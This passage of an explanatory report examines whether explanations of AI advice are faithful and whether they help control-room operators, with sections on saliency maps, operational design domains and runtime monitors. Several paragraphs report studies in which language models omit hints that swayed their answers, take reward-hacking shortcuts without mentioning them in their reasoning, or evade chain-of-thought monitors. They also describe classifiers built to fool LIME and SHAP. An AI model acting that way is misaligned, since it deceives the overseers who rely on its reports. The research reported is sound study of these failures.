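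A faster method calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This takes about as long as a few ordinary predictions. Occlusion needs one prediction for each position of the rectangle. On an image 512 pixels wide and high, a 32-pixel square moved 16 pixels at a time has 961 positions, which take nearly ten seconds at 10 milliseconds each. In that time, two light aircraft flying towards each other, each at 60 metres per second, would close more than a kilometre, so an occlusion map is more useful to engineers than to pilots.

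LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, greys out random combinations of patches in an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The simple model only has to match the network for inputs close to that image. Cima and colleagues write the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity as a sum to be minimised, L + Ω, where L measures how badly the simple model matches the network near the image and Ω measures how complicated the simple model is. A more readable explanation will generally be less accurate or apply to a narrower range of similar images.

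Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. LIME's map for a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. A test on similar photographs could have missed the fault, so the example is a good case for using explanations during development. A railway could use the same method to check whether an obstacle detector responds to the obstacle or to the ballast around it.

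Engineers can also look inside an image network, for example by generating pictures that strongly activate one of its parts. Cima and colleagues regard such methods as sanity checks that may expose a faulty network but cannot show that a network behaves correctly. They add that published examples are often the most interpretable ones, which introduces selection bias.

### Tests that found explanations unfaithful

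The husky map is convincing partly because the researchers already knew the model relied on snow. In ordinary use nobody knows what the model relies on, and people tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. Faithfulness tests instead try to measure how closely the explanation reflects the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting from the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful saliency map should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives sharper maps, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training, so a crisp outline of an aircraft may reveal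 almost nothing about the network.

LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, because they query the model with artificial inputs that often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that recognised those inputs. One classifier predicted reoffending from race alone on real cases but used an irrelevant feature on artificial ones, and the explanations reported the irrelevant feature. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to hide that a model that advises on grid congestion favours the supplier's own power stations. An honest supplier's explanations can also mislead if the artificial inputs describe impossible grid states and the model happens to behave differently on them.

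Methods can also contradict each other on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order, or whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their work, and many settled them by choosing a favourite method or whichever explanation matched their intuition. A supplier can therefore choose the explanation that makes its system look best, though disagreement alone doesn't prove that every method is wrong, since methods may measure different things.

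Later work found limits that better software cannot remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for sufficiently rich classes of model, SHAP and related methods can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, such as predicting how the output will respond to a change in an input. They recommend defining the task first and testing the model on it directly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give examples in which even exactly calculated scores mislead people about which inputs matter more, and propose a different definition of v(S) that avoids the known failures. The new definition would help with future software, but a SHAP chart in an existing product very probably uses the old one.

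These results make one of EASA's objectives hard to meet. Under the 2024 concept paper, developers should ensure that each operational explanation is valid, but this objective, unlike most of the neighbouring ones, has no suggested means of compliance. The developer of the congestion adviser could start by testing its explanations in a simulator. If the chart attributes a recommendation mainly to an outage, the developer can put the line back into service, recalculate every measurement and see how much the recommendation changes. Repeating this for several thousand past recommendations would give an error rate for the explanations, which the supplier could state alongside the error rate for the advice.

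### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can give a fluent reason for its answer, and many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Operators may find such text easier to use than a chart. Experimenters test the text's faithfulness by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether it mentions the change.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). On a set of 13 tasks, the cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 of the models' explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

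The models of 2025, trained to reason at length, did better but were far from reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Claude's unfaithful passages were longer on average than its faithful ones, at 2,064 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 1,439.

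The same researchers trained models in environments where an unintended shortcut earned a high reward. The models learned to take the shortcut in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six environments it appeared in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. An AI congestion adviser could learn a similar shortcut from a badly designed reward, and a developer who checked only its written reasoning would probably miss it.

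Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both and supported each with a plausible argument. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude did very well on this test but poorly on the hints, probably because the paired questions reveal only contradictions, and a model can be consistent while leaving out what influenced it.

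*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also compared a model's account with its internal calculations, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the correct answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used.

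A model's self-reports sometimes reflect what happens inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found a more practical reason for optimism in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task is too hard to complete without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to do part of the calculation in the text, which makes it harder to leave out what matters.

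Suppliers have since released newer models, and these percentages may not apply to them. A buyer would need the hint test repeated on the model in the product, using hints relevant to grid operation, such as a note that the shift supervisor prefers a certain breaker.

Many control-room products would instead use a language model to put another model's output into words. The explanation can then be no more faithful than the information the language model receives. If it receives only the other model's recommendation, its explanation is a guess about why someone might recommend that action. If it also receives the line loads the other model calculated, software can check every figure in the explanation against them.

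### Whether readable models are less accurate

One way to avoid these problems is to use a readable model, which Rudin argues often does not reduce accuracy. Cima and colleagues leave such models out of their survey because they assume that simpler models could not reach the required performance in the applications they consider. That assumption is plausible for detecting aircraft in images, but published comparisons for grids and traffic show mixed results.

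Readable models have won a competition in forecasting electricity demand. Gaillard, Goude and Nedellec (2016), in *Additive models and robust aggregation for GEFCom2014*, describe the method that took first place in the load track of an international forecasting competition. They also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, but their best results for load came from generalised additive models. Such a model adds up separate curves for temperature, time of day and other inputs, and an engineer can plot and inspect each curve. The competition took place in 2014, so the result may not hold against today's models.

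In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) compared two agents on simulated grids, in a task close to the congestion adviser's job. One used reinforcement learning, and the other was a rule-based agent that tries out possible switching actions in a simulator and picks the best. Checking actions against the N-1 rule, along with other changes, improved the rule-based agent's performance by 27 per cent. The rule-based agent, whose procedure is readable, then performed about as well as the learned one but needed much more computing time. Whether that matters depends on how many minutes the operator has.

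Traffic forecasting gives a less favourable result. Li, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, predicted speeds at 207 sensors on Los Angeles highways. A historical average, which anyone can understand, had a mean error of 4.16 miles per hour. Their neural network's error was 2.77 (33 per cent lower) for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 (13 per cent lower) for forecasts an hour ahead. The network probably did better because it models how congestion spreads from one road to the next. But the historical average was only a baseline, so the comparison does not show how close a carefully designed readable model could have come.

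A buyer can find out whether an opaque model outperforms a readable one on a particular network by asking the supplier to run both through the same test, with comparable effort spent on each. If the readable congestion adviser resolves 96 per cent of overloads and the opaque one 97, the opaque one would resolve about 36 more at 3,650 recommendations a year. The buyer can then check whether each of those cases was a minor overload or one that could have caused a blackout.

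## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An explanation can accurately describe how a model works and still fail to improve an operator's decisions, or make them worse. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions of people who receive the explanation with those of people who do not.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation improves decisions if it helps operators accept good advice and reject bad advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as some drivers do when they use automation outside the conditions it was built for. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

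Suppose the congestion adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad, and its supplier then adds explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 81 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All recommendations accepted | 86 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 87 |

With explanations, the operator accepts more advice and makes one more correct decision, but carries out nine bad switching actions instead of five. If rejecting good advice adds a few minutes of work while a bad action could black out a region, the explanations have made the grid less safe. A supplier who measured only acceptance would report a success. A supplier who asked operators how much they trusted or liked the tool would too, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. To measure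 over-reliance, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong.

### Air traffic controllers

Some of the most relevant experiments involve air traffic controllers, who must turn, climb or descend aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports an experiment from the European project MAHALO. It tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand in a simulator. The researchers used these solutions to create advice that matched either each controller's own habits or the group's. A separate model searched for an optimal solution without using either set of habits.

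Several weeks later, each controller received advice in 18 simulator runs, with one of three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed the recommended heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the third also gave the model's target separation distance in text.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded, and the trend was negative. This is probably because the explanations let controllers compare the model's separation distance with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advice changed its separation by a median of 0 nautical miles, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should aim to help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation,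 though this may reduce acceptance.

The controllers used the explanation mostly to check the advice against their own preferences. The experiment varied how well the advice matched their habits but not whether it was safe, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have helped them catch a dangerous recommendation.

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared a plain recommendation with two kinds of explanation. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports a test with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work. (The abstract reverses the two numbers.) Participants watched a 45-second video of a conflict, studied a proposed solution for up to a minute, and drew the solution they would use. The "black box" display showed only the recommended routes and instructions. A heat map added the areas where each aircraft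 could safely fly, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step with alternatives.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, saying it was easier to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the students favoured it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Participants' trust in the advice did not differ significantly between the displays.

These are preferences, and the experts may have favoured the black box partly because it resembled their existing tools. The results cover ratings, stated agreement and physiological measurements, and don't show which display led to the safest solutions. But the experts' complaint about time is serious, because a controller who spends a minute on one conflict is not watching the rest of the sector.

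### Grid and railway operators

There is less evidence on grid and railway operators. The AI4REALNET project set out to evaluate AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It also mentions protocols for measuring operators' trust, workload and experience of the software, but gives no results from operators.

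Slides that AI4REALNET (2026) presented in February show the power-grid set-up, in which an interface called InteractiveAI connects the operator to a simulated grid and to an AI assistant with an alarm function. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe earlier work on such alarms, in which an agent warns the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. Such an alarm might reduce over-reliance more than an explanation would, because it shows the operator which recommendations need checking. The evaluators could test this by recording what operators do with faulty recommendations when the alarm sounds and when it fails to sound.

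### Experiments in other fields

Researchers have tested explanations much more often on tasks outside power grids and transport. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people recruited online to judge the sentiment of book and beer reviews and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

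A broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

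A grid company that must keep an operator in charge should ask whether the operator does better with the adviser than without it, and the review's findings on that point are encouraging. If the company could let the adviser act alone, it should also ask whether the operator's corrections do more good than harm.

Online participants may know too little to challenge an AI, so experiments on professionals are more informative. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with explanations. That improvement was not statistically significant, even though some explanations highlighted parts of the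 X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps as explanations of an AI's advice. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Compared with advice from the same kind of AI without explanations, the heat maps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7.

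A plausible reason for the difference is that the heat maps pointed to something people could check. A worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a scratch, but a clinician who sees that part of a lung influenced a pneumonia diagnosis still has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the advice.

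### Designs that reduced over-reliance

The finding that explanations mainly increase acceptance is a good objection to many explanations, but not to all. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people in five studies to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced it. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and accept the advice unchecked when checking seems too much work.

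An operator can quickly check a claim about a line's spare capacity, but checking a chart of 40 input weights might take longer than solving the problem without the adviser. On this account, the chart would do little to reduce over-reliance even if it showed exactly how the adviser reached its recommendation.

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If a company lets its operators choose the interface they like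 best, they might therefore choose one that leads to worse decisions.

### Evaluative AI and GridOptions

In *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that a recommendation followed by an explanation invites people to accept or reject a single answer instead of working through the problem. He proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person considers several possible decisions and the software supplies evidence for and against each, without having to recommend one.

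In *Towards the new XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that participants who saw evidence for and against possible answers decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations. The participants who saw evidence also rejected good advice slightly more often. That drawback would be acceptable when a grid operator has time to reconsider, but not when a line is about to disconnect.

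GridOptions, a tool that the transmission operator TenneT built for its Dutch control room, puts part of this idea into practice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues connect it with evaluative AI because it offers operators several plans and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. They describe it both as "the first" tool of its kind and as "one of the first".

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which helps operators plan the next day's switching in part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It can change the configuration of nine substations. A substation's lines meet at metal bars called busbars, and opening a switch between two busbars separates the lines on one from those on the other. The tool considers configurations with up to three of these switches open.

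It uses a simplified calculation to find the load on each line in normal operation and under the N-1 rule. It discards most of the unsuitable configurations and then looks for plans, which specify a configuration for every time step of the day. If τ_t is the configuration at time t, each plan has a total cost

C = Σ_t Σ_k w_k c_k(τ_{t−1}, τ_t)

where c_k is the cost under objective k and w_k is the weight given to that objective. The objectives include low line loads, few switching operations and few open switches. For each set of weights, a shortest-path algorithm, the kind that route planners use, finds the plan with the lowest total.

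The weights matter because the objectives conflict. Suppose plan A needs one switching operation and leaves the worst line at 96 per cent of its limit, while plan B needs four and leaves it at 88 per cent. If each operation counts as much as 1 percentage point of load, the totals are 97 for A and 92 for B, and B is better because its total is lower. If each counts as much as 4 points, the totals are 100 and 104, and A is better. GridOptions samples many sets of weights rather than fixing one in advance, groups the resulting plans by the substations they use, and selects 20 to 30 that differ from one another. TenneT's standard grid software then recalculates the loads under these plans more precisely.

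The operator sees a table with a row of results for each plan. For each time step, it shows the heaviest line load with all components working, the heaviest line load after the worst single loss, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open switches. Loads above warning levels are marked in yellow and red. The operator can open a plan to see the result of losing each component, so the explanation is about the grid rather than the algorithm.

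Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the tool's plans were significantly better than the ones operators often considered. But up to 30 unfamiliar plans a day could have overloaded the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before using it. Recalculating everything daily also took too long. TenneT therefore deployed a fixed shortlist of plans, which it recalculates for each day's forecast and revises with the operators about once a month.

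All of the tool's users took part in a later user-experience study and gave it high scores on almost every measure. The published results are good evidence that the plans can relieve congestion and that operators like the tool. They don't include a controlled comparison between the decisions operators make when given several options and those they make when given a single recommendation.

Showing several options is clearly better than giving a single recommendation when the operator has information the software lacks, for example that a crew is working at one of the substations. An operator using GridOptions can then pick a plan that uses other substations, instead of having to reject the only recommendation and start again. The table also shows the drawbacks of the preferred plan, whereas an explanation attached to a single recommendation may give only reasons to accept it.

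Operators could still choose the top row without reading the rest. All the plans depend on the same forecast, so an unexpected change in the wind could make them all wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that the tool still needs a measure of uncertainty and does not let operators enter their own plans for comparison. It therefore lacks a central part of evaluative AI, which is letting people test their own ideas against the evidence.

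Operators can improve such tools by explaining their decisions to the developers. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) presented operators with proposed configurations, asked whether they would use them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for the software. This could reduce the bad advice that reaches the control room, which is safer than relying on operators to catch it. Newer algorithms also consider what operators want. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) optimise four objectives, including the number of switching actions and the worst line load after a component fails.

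### Time, workload and loss of skill

GridOptions works partly because its users plan the evening before and can wait about an hour for results. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 and switching takes four minutes, the operator must decide by 14:16. A recommendation that arrives at 14:13 leaves three minutes to read the explanation, check it and consider an alternative.

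| Time to decide | Example | Explanations that people can use |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Voltage rising out of control | A warning or a single figure, and what operators learned in training |
| Minutes | An overloaded line or a blocked railway track | The predicted effects of two or three options |
| Hours | Tomorrow's switching plan | Comparisons of many plans, and tests of the operator's own ideas |
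| Days or longer | An investigation after an incident | Recorded inputs and outputs, replays and attribution charts |

Railway dispatchers may face different time limits in a single shift. According to Mussi and colleagues, an accident or technical failure can require a decision within minutes, while rerouting trains around a temporary obstruction may allow a few hours. A supplier should therefore state which decisions an explanation is meant for and how long people take to use it.

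Workload can leave operators even less time. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) note in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that renewable energy makes congestion more frequent and requires grid operators to follow more information across several systems. Another screen of explanations gives them more to follow. ARTIMATION's participants warned that heat maps could hide important parts of the radar display, and that a controller absorbed in a storyboard might lose track of other aircraft. Most wanted to call up the tools only when needed, particularly in complex situations. But in those situations they found the two displays with explanations less useful than the plain recommendation, because those displays took longer to read.

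Controllers also worried about losing their skills if they came to depend on the tool. Evidence from medicine suggests this concern is reasonable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. A grid operator whose skills had declined might struggle to relieve an overload if the tool failed.

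Explanations do not necessarily help people learn from an AI's advice. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina asked people to make nutritional decisions with simulated AI advice. Participants who received a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions but did not learn. Those who received only an explanation and had to reach their own answer made better decisions and also learned. A company could use explanations without recommendations in training, where slow decisions do no harm. ARTIMATION's participants also thought detailed explanations were more useful in training than in live control, though two warned that trainees who started using the software too early might copy it before developing their own strategies.

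### From experiments to control rooms

Results from students and online volunteers are a poor guide to how much professionals will rely on AI. In ARTIMATION, students trusted the advice more than experts did and found every display more acceptable. Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume theirs was better, so they may be more prone to under-reliance. But the biased model misled clinicians in their own field, so expertise is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

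Simulators let researchers test professionals safely, but they change some of the conditions that affect how much operators rely on AI. ARTIMATION's participants handled one conflict at a time and had little training with the tool. Participants in any experiment may also be more alert than staff on an ordinary night shift. An operator who has seen the congestion adviser succeed for months may stop checking it, and a test of a few hours would not reveal that.

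Faulty advice is also more common in experiments than it should be in service. If the adviser makes 3,650 recommendations a year and 30 are wrong, an operator team sees an error about once every 12 days. Participants who see an error in one of every ten recommendations have much more reason to stay suspicious, so an experiment may underestimate over-reliance in the control room.

Waiting for real errors would take too long. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 50 to 30 per cent with reasonable confidence, a trial would need roughly 90 bad recommendations with explanations and 90 without. At 30 errors a year, collecting these would take six years, and the operators would have carried out many of the bad actions. A company could collect the same number during regular simulator training by giving 30 operators six faulty recommendations each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because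 decisions by the same operator tend to resemble each other. Spreading the faulty recommendations over several months, among many correct ones, would make the test more like ordinary work.

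## Stating the conditions under which a system is meant to work

Operators will get bad advice less often if they use a tool only in the conditions its developers prepared it for. The supplier states those conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD protects people only if it includes every important condition and a person or device notices when those conditions no longer hold.

### Road vehicles and aviation

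The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from road vehicles. The engineering society SAE International defines it in its standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A driving feature's ODD is the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as weather, geography, time of day and types of road and traffic. Only a Level 5 car, which could drive wherever a person can, would have an unlimited ODD.

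ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives suppliers a table format for writing down an ODD. It groups conditions into scenery (anything fixed in place), environment (such as weather and radio connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each row includes or excludes a condition, and the system has to work in every combination of the included conditions. Readers may assume that a condition missing from the table doesn't affect the system, so developers have to check this.

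EASA's 2024 concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, uses the words differently. It calls the conditions for a whole system the "operational domain" and uses "ODD" only for the conditions of the AI component inside it. A carmaker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's operational domain. EASA added the narrower term because engineers need more detail than users do. A pilot may need to know only that a camera-based landing aid works in daylight, but the engineers who collect its training images also need to know how much the camera blurs when it vibrates.

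EASA also wants the component's ODD to give the distribution of each condition as well as its range. Two power grids could both have loads between 8 and 20 gigawatts (GW), but one might exceed 17 GW for 2 per cent of the year and the other for 30 per cent. A model with a good average record on the first grid might do much worse on the second. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes this focus on data as a departure from the approach for road vehicles, where developers build ODDs from driving scenarios.

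The component's ODD can be narrower than the system's operational domain, and something else must then handle the remaining conditions. It is occasionally wider. For example, developers might train the congestion adviser on loads up to 22 GW so that 20 GW is not at the edge of its training data.

### Deriving the component's ODD from the system's domain

EASA sets objectives for this work but does not prescribe a method. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method developed at the German Aerospace Center. Developers first describe the system's users and typical situations, including some outside its intended conditions. They use these descriptions to write the operational domain as a table in the ISO style. They then divide the system's task into functions and mark the ones that use machine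 learning.

For each row of the table, they decide whether the condition matters to the machine-learning component and convert it into quantities the component receives. They also add conditions that arise inside the system, such as sensor errors. Finally, experts review the result for mistakes and omissions.

Werner and colleagues tried the method on PYCASX, research software that uses neural networks to help pilots avoid mid-air collisions. Its operational domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet at any latitude and longitude. One component of the software advises pilots only on climbing or descending. That advice does not depend on where the aircraft is, so the researchers dropped latitude and longitude from the component's ODD. They also replaced altitude with the difference in height between the two aircraft.

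The range of that difference follows from other rows. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the component considers encounters up to 60 seconds ahead, so the greatest relevant difference is

(5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet.

Engineers can now check whether the training data include enough encounters across the whole range from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

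Two other entries in the ODD are less realistic. It sets both GPS error and the pilot's reaction time at zero, in line with earlier research. If two aircraft are closing at 10,000 feet a minute and a pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft lose 833 feet of separation in that time. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero excludes every flight with a human pilot. Such entries are acceptable in a prototype, but the buyer of a finished product should check for them.

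The number of conditions in an ODD also matters. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD with one that MLEAP, a European research project, wrote for a similar collision-avoidance system. The MLEAP ODD has six ranges, less than half the number of conditions in theirs, and omits the type of aircraft. Data on helicopters could therefore enter the training set unnoticed, and no monitor would check for helicopters in flight.

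### An ODD for the congestion adviser

The adviser's supplier might state five conditions.

| Condition | Limit | How the control room can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Total load | 8 to 20 GW | Meters across the grid |
| Wind and solar | Up to 60 per cent of supply | Meters at large plants, estimates for rooftop panels |
| Lines out for maintenance | At most one | Outage schedule and breaker positions |
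| Age of measurements | Under 60 seconds | Time stamps |
| Severe-storm warning | None in force | Messages from the weather service |

Whether a grid is inside the operational design domain (ODD) can depend on load as well as wind. Wind farms producing 6 GW would supply 30 per cent of a 20 GW load on a winter evening but 75 per cent of an 8 GW load at night, which would exceed a limit of 60 per cent. The share of load met by wind and solar is also partly an estimate, because most rooftop panels are not metered. If the estimate can be wrong by 3 percentage points, an adviser with a 60 per cent limit should stop at 57 per cent.

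The German Aerospace Center's method would also show that the model does not receive the storm warning, because its inputs are voltages, line loads and breaker positions. Those readings may look normal in the hour before a storm, so separate software or a person has to watch for the warning.

The limit of one line out for maintenance is ambiguous. If a fault disconnects a second line, the supplier could argue that the adviser is still inside its operational design domain (ODD) because only one line is out "for maintenance", and the operator could reasonably disagree. A network with 400 lines has 79,800 possible pairs of lost lines, and the supplier may not have tested any of them. The limit should therefore apply to every line that is out, whatever the reason, unless the supplier has tested the adviser with two lines missing.

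### Testing combinations of conditions

A supplier could test the adviser at every load with moderate wind and all lines in service, then at every level of wind with a moderate load, and then with a line out on an ordinary day. The adviser might pass all these tests and still fail when a high load, strong wind and a line outage occur together. The power from the lost line shifts to neighbouring lines, which the high load has already brought close to their limits, while the wind pushes power across the grid in an unusual direction.

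To measure how many combinations the tests cover, engineers can divide each range into bands. Suppose they use four bands for load, four for wind and solar, three for the age of measurements, and two for lines out of service (none or one). The storm condition has only one permitted value, so they can leave it out of the count. This gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 full combinations and 62 pairs of bands from different conditions.

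| Test plan | Single bands covered | Pairs covered | Full combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tests | 13 of 13 | At most 24 of 62 | 4 of 96 |
| 16 well-chosen tests | 13 of 13 | 62 of 62 | 16 of 96 |
| 96 tests | 13 of 13 | 62 of 62 | 96 of 96 |

With four tests, a supplier could truthfully claim to have tested every band of every condition, although 92 of the 96 combinations remain untested.

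Testing every pair of conditions is often a good compromise for conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger about 93 per cent of the failures in a NASA database system. The figure was lower for some other programs, and a few failures needed as many as six conditions at once. Learned models may not follow the same pattern, because training mixes all the inputs together.

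The bands also group different conditions together. "One line out" could mean any of 400 lines, and treating each separately raises the number of combinations from 96 to 19,248. A simulator can run that many cases, but each combination still contains many grid states, and success in one state is only weak evidence that the system will work in the others.

Some combinations are rare, so engineers can also weight coverage by time. If the tested combinations account for 95 per cent of the hours in a year, the adviser will operate in untested ones for the other 438 hours. The unweighted figure is still useful, because the rare combinations may be the dangerous ones.

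An operational design domain (ODD) written as a plain table can't express limits that depend on each other, such as a maximum load of 20 GW with every line in service but 17 GW with one out. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their format. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a project, still in development, that models these dependencies explicitly. Its software is meant to generate test scenarios inside the ODD and at its edges, measure how much of the ODD they cover, and use the same ODD to supervise the system in operation. Simulated flights can include rain, snow and fog.

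### How a runtime monitor detects an exit

A runtime monitor checks whether the system is still inside its ODD. EASA wants the system to be able to check the range and distribution of its inputs, as well as its outputs and confidence level, and to record the results.

The simplest checks are range checks. For the adviser, five comparisons take a fraction of a second and would catch a load of 21 GW or a measurement two minutes old. They would not have caught the 2003 fault at FirstEnergy, because most measurements stayed valid while the alarm program was frozen. The adviser's monitor should therefore also check when the adviser last completed a calculation.

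A range check looks at one input at a time and can miss an impossible combination. Suppose two line loads normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On a day when one is two standard deviations above its average and the other is two below, each may be within its own range. To detect the mismatch, a monitor can measure the distance from the training data with a formula that takes correlation into account:

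D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current set of readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much the readings vary and how they vary together. For two standardised readings z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

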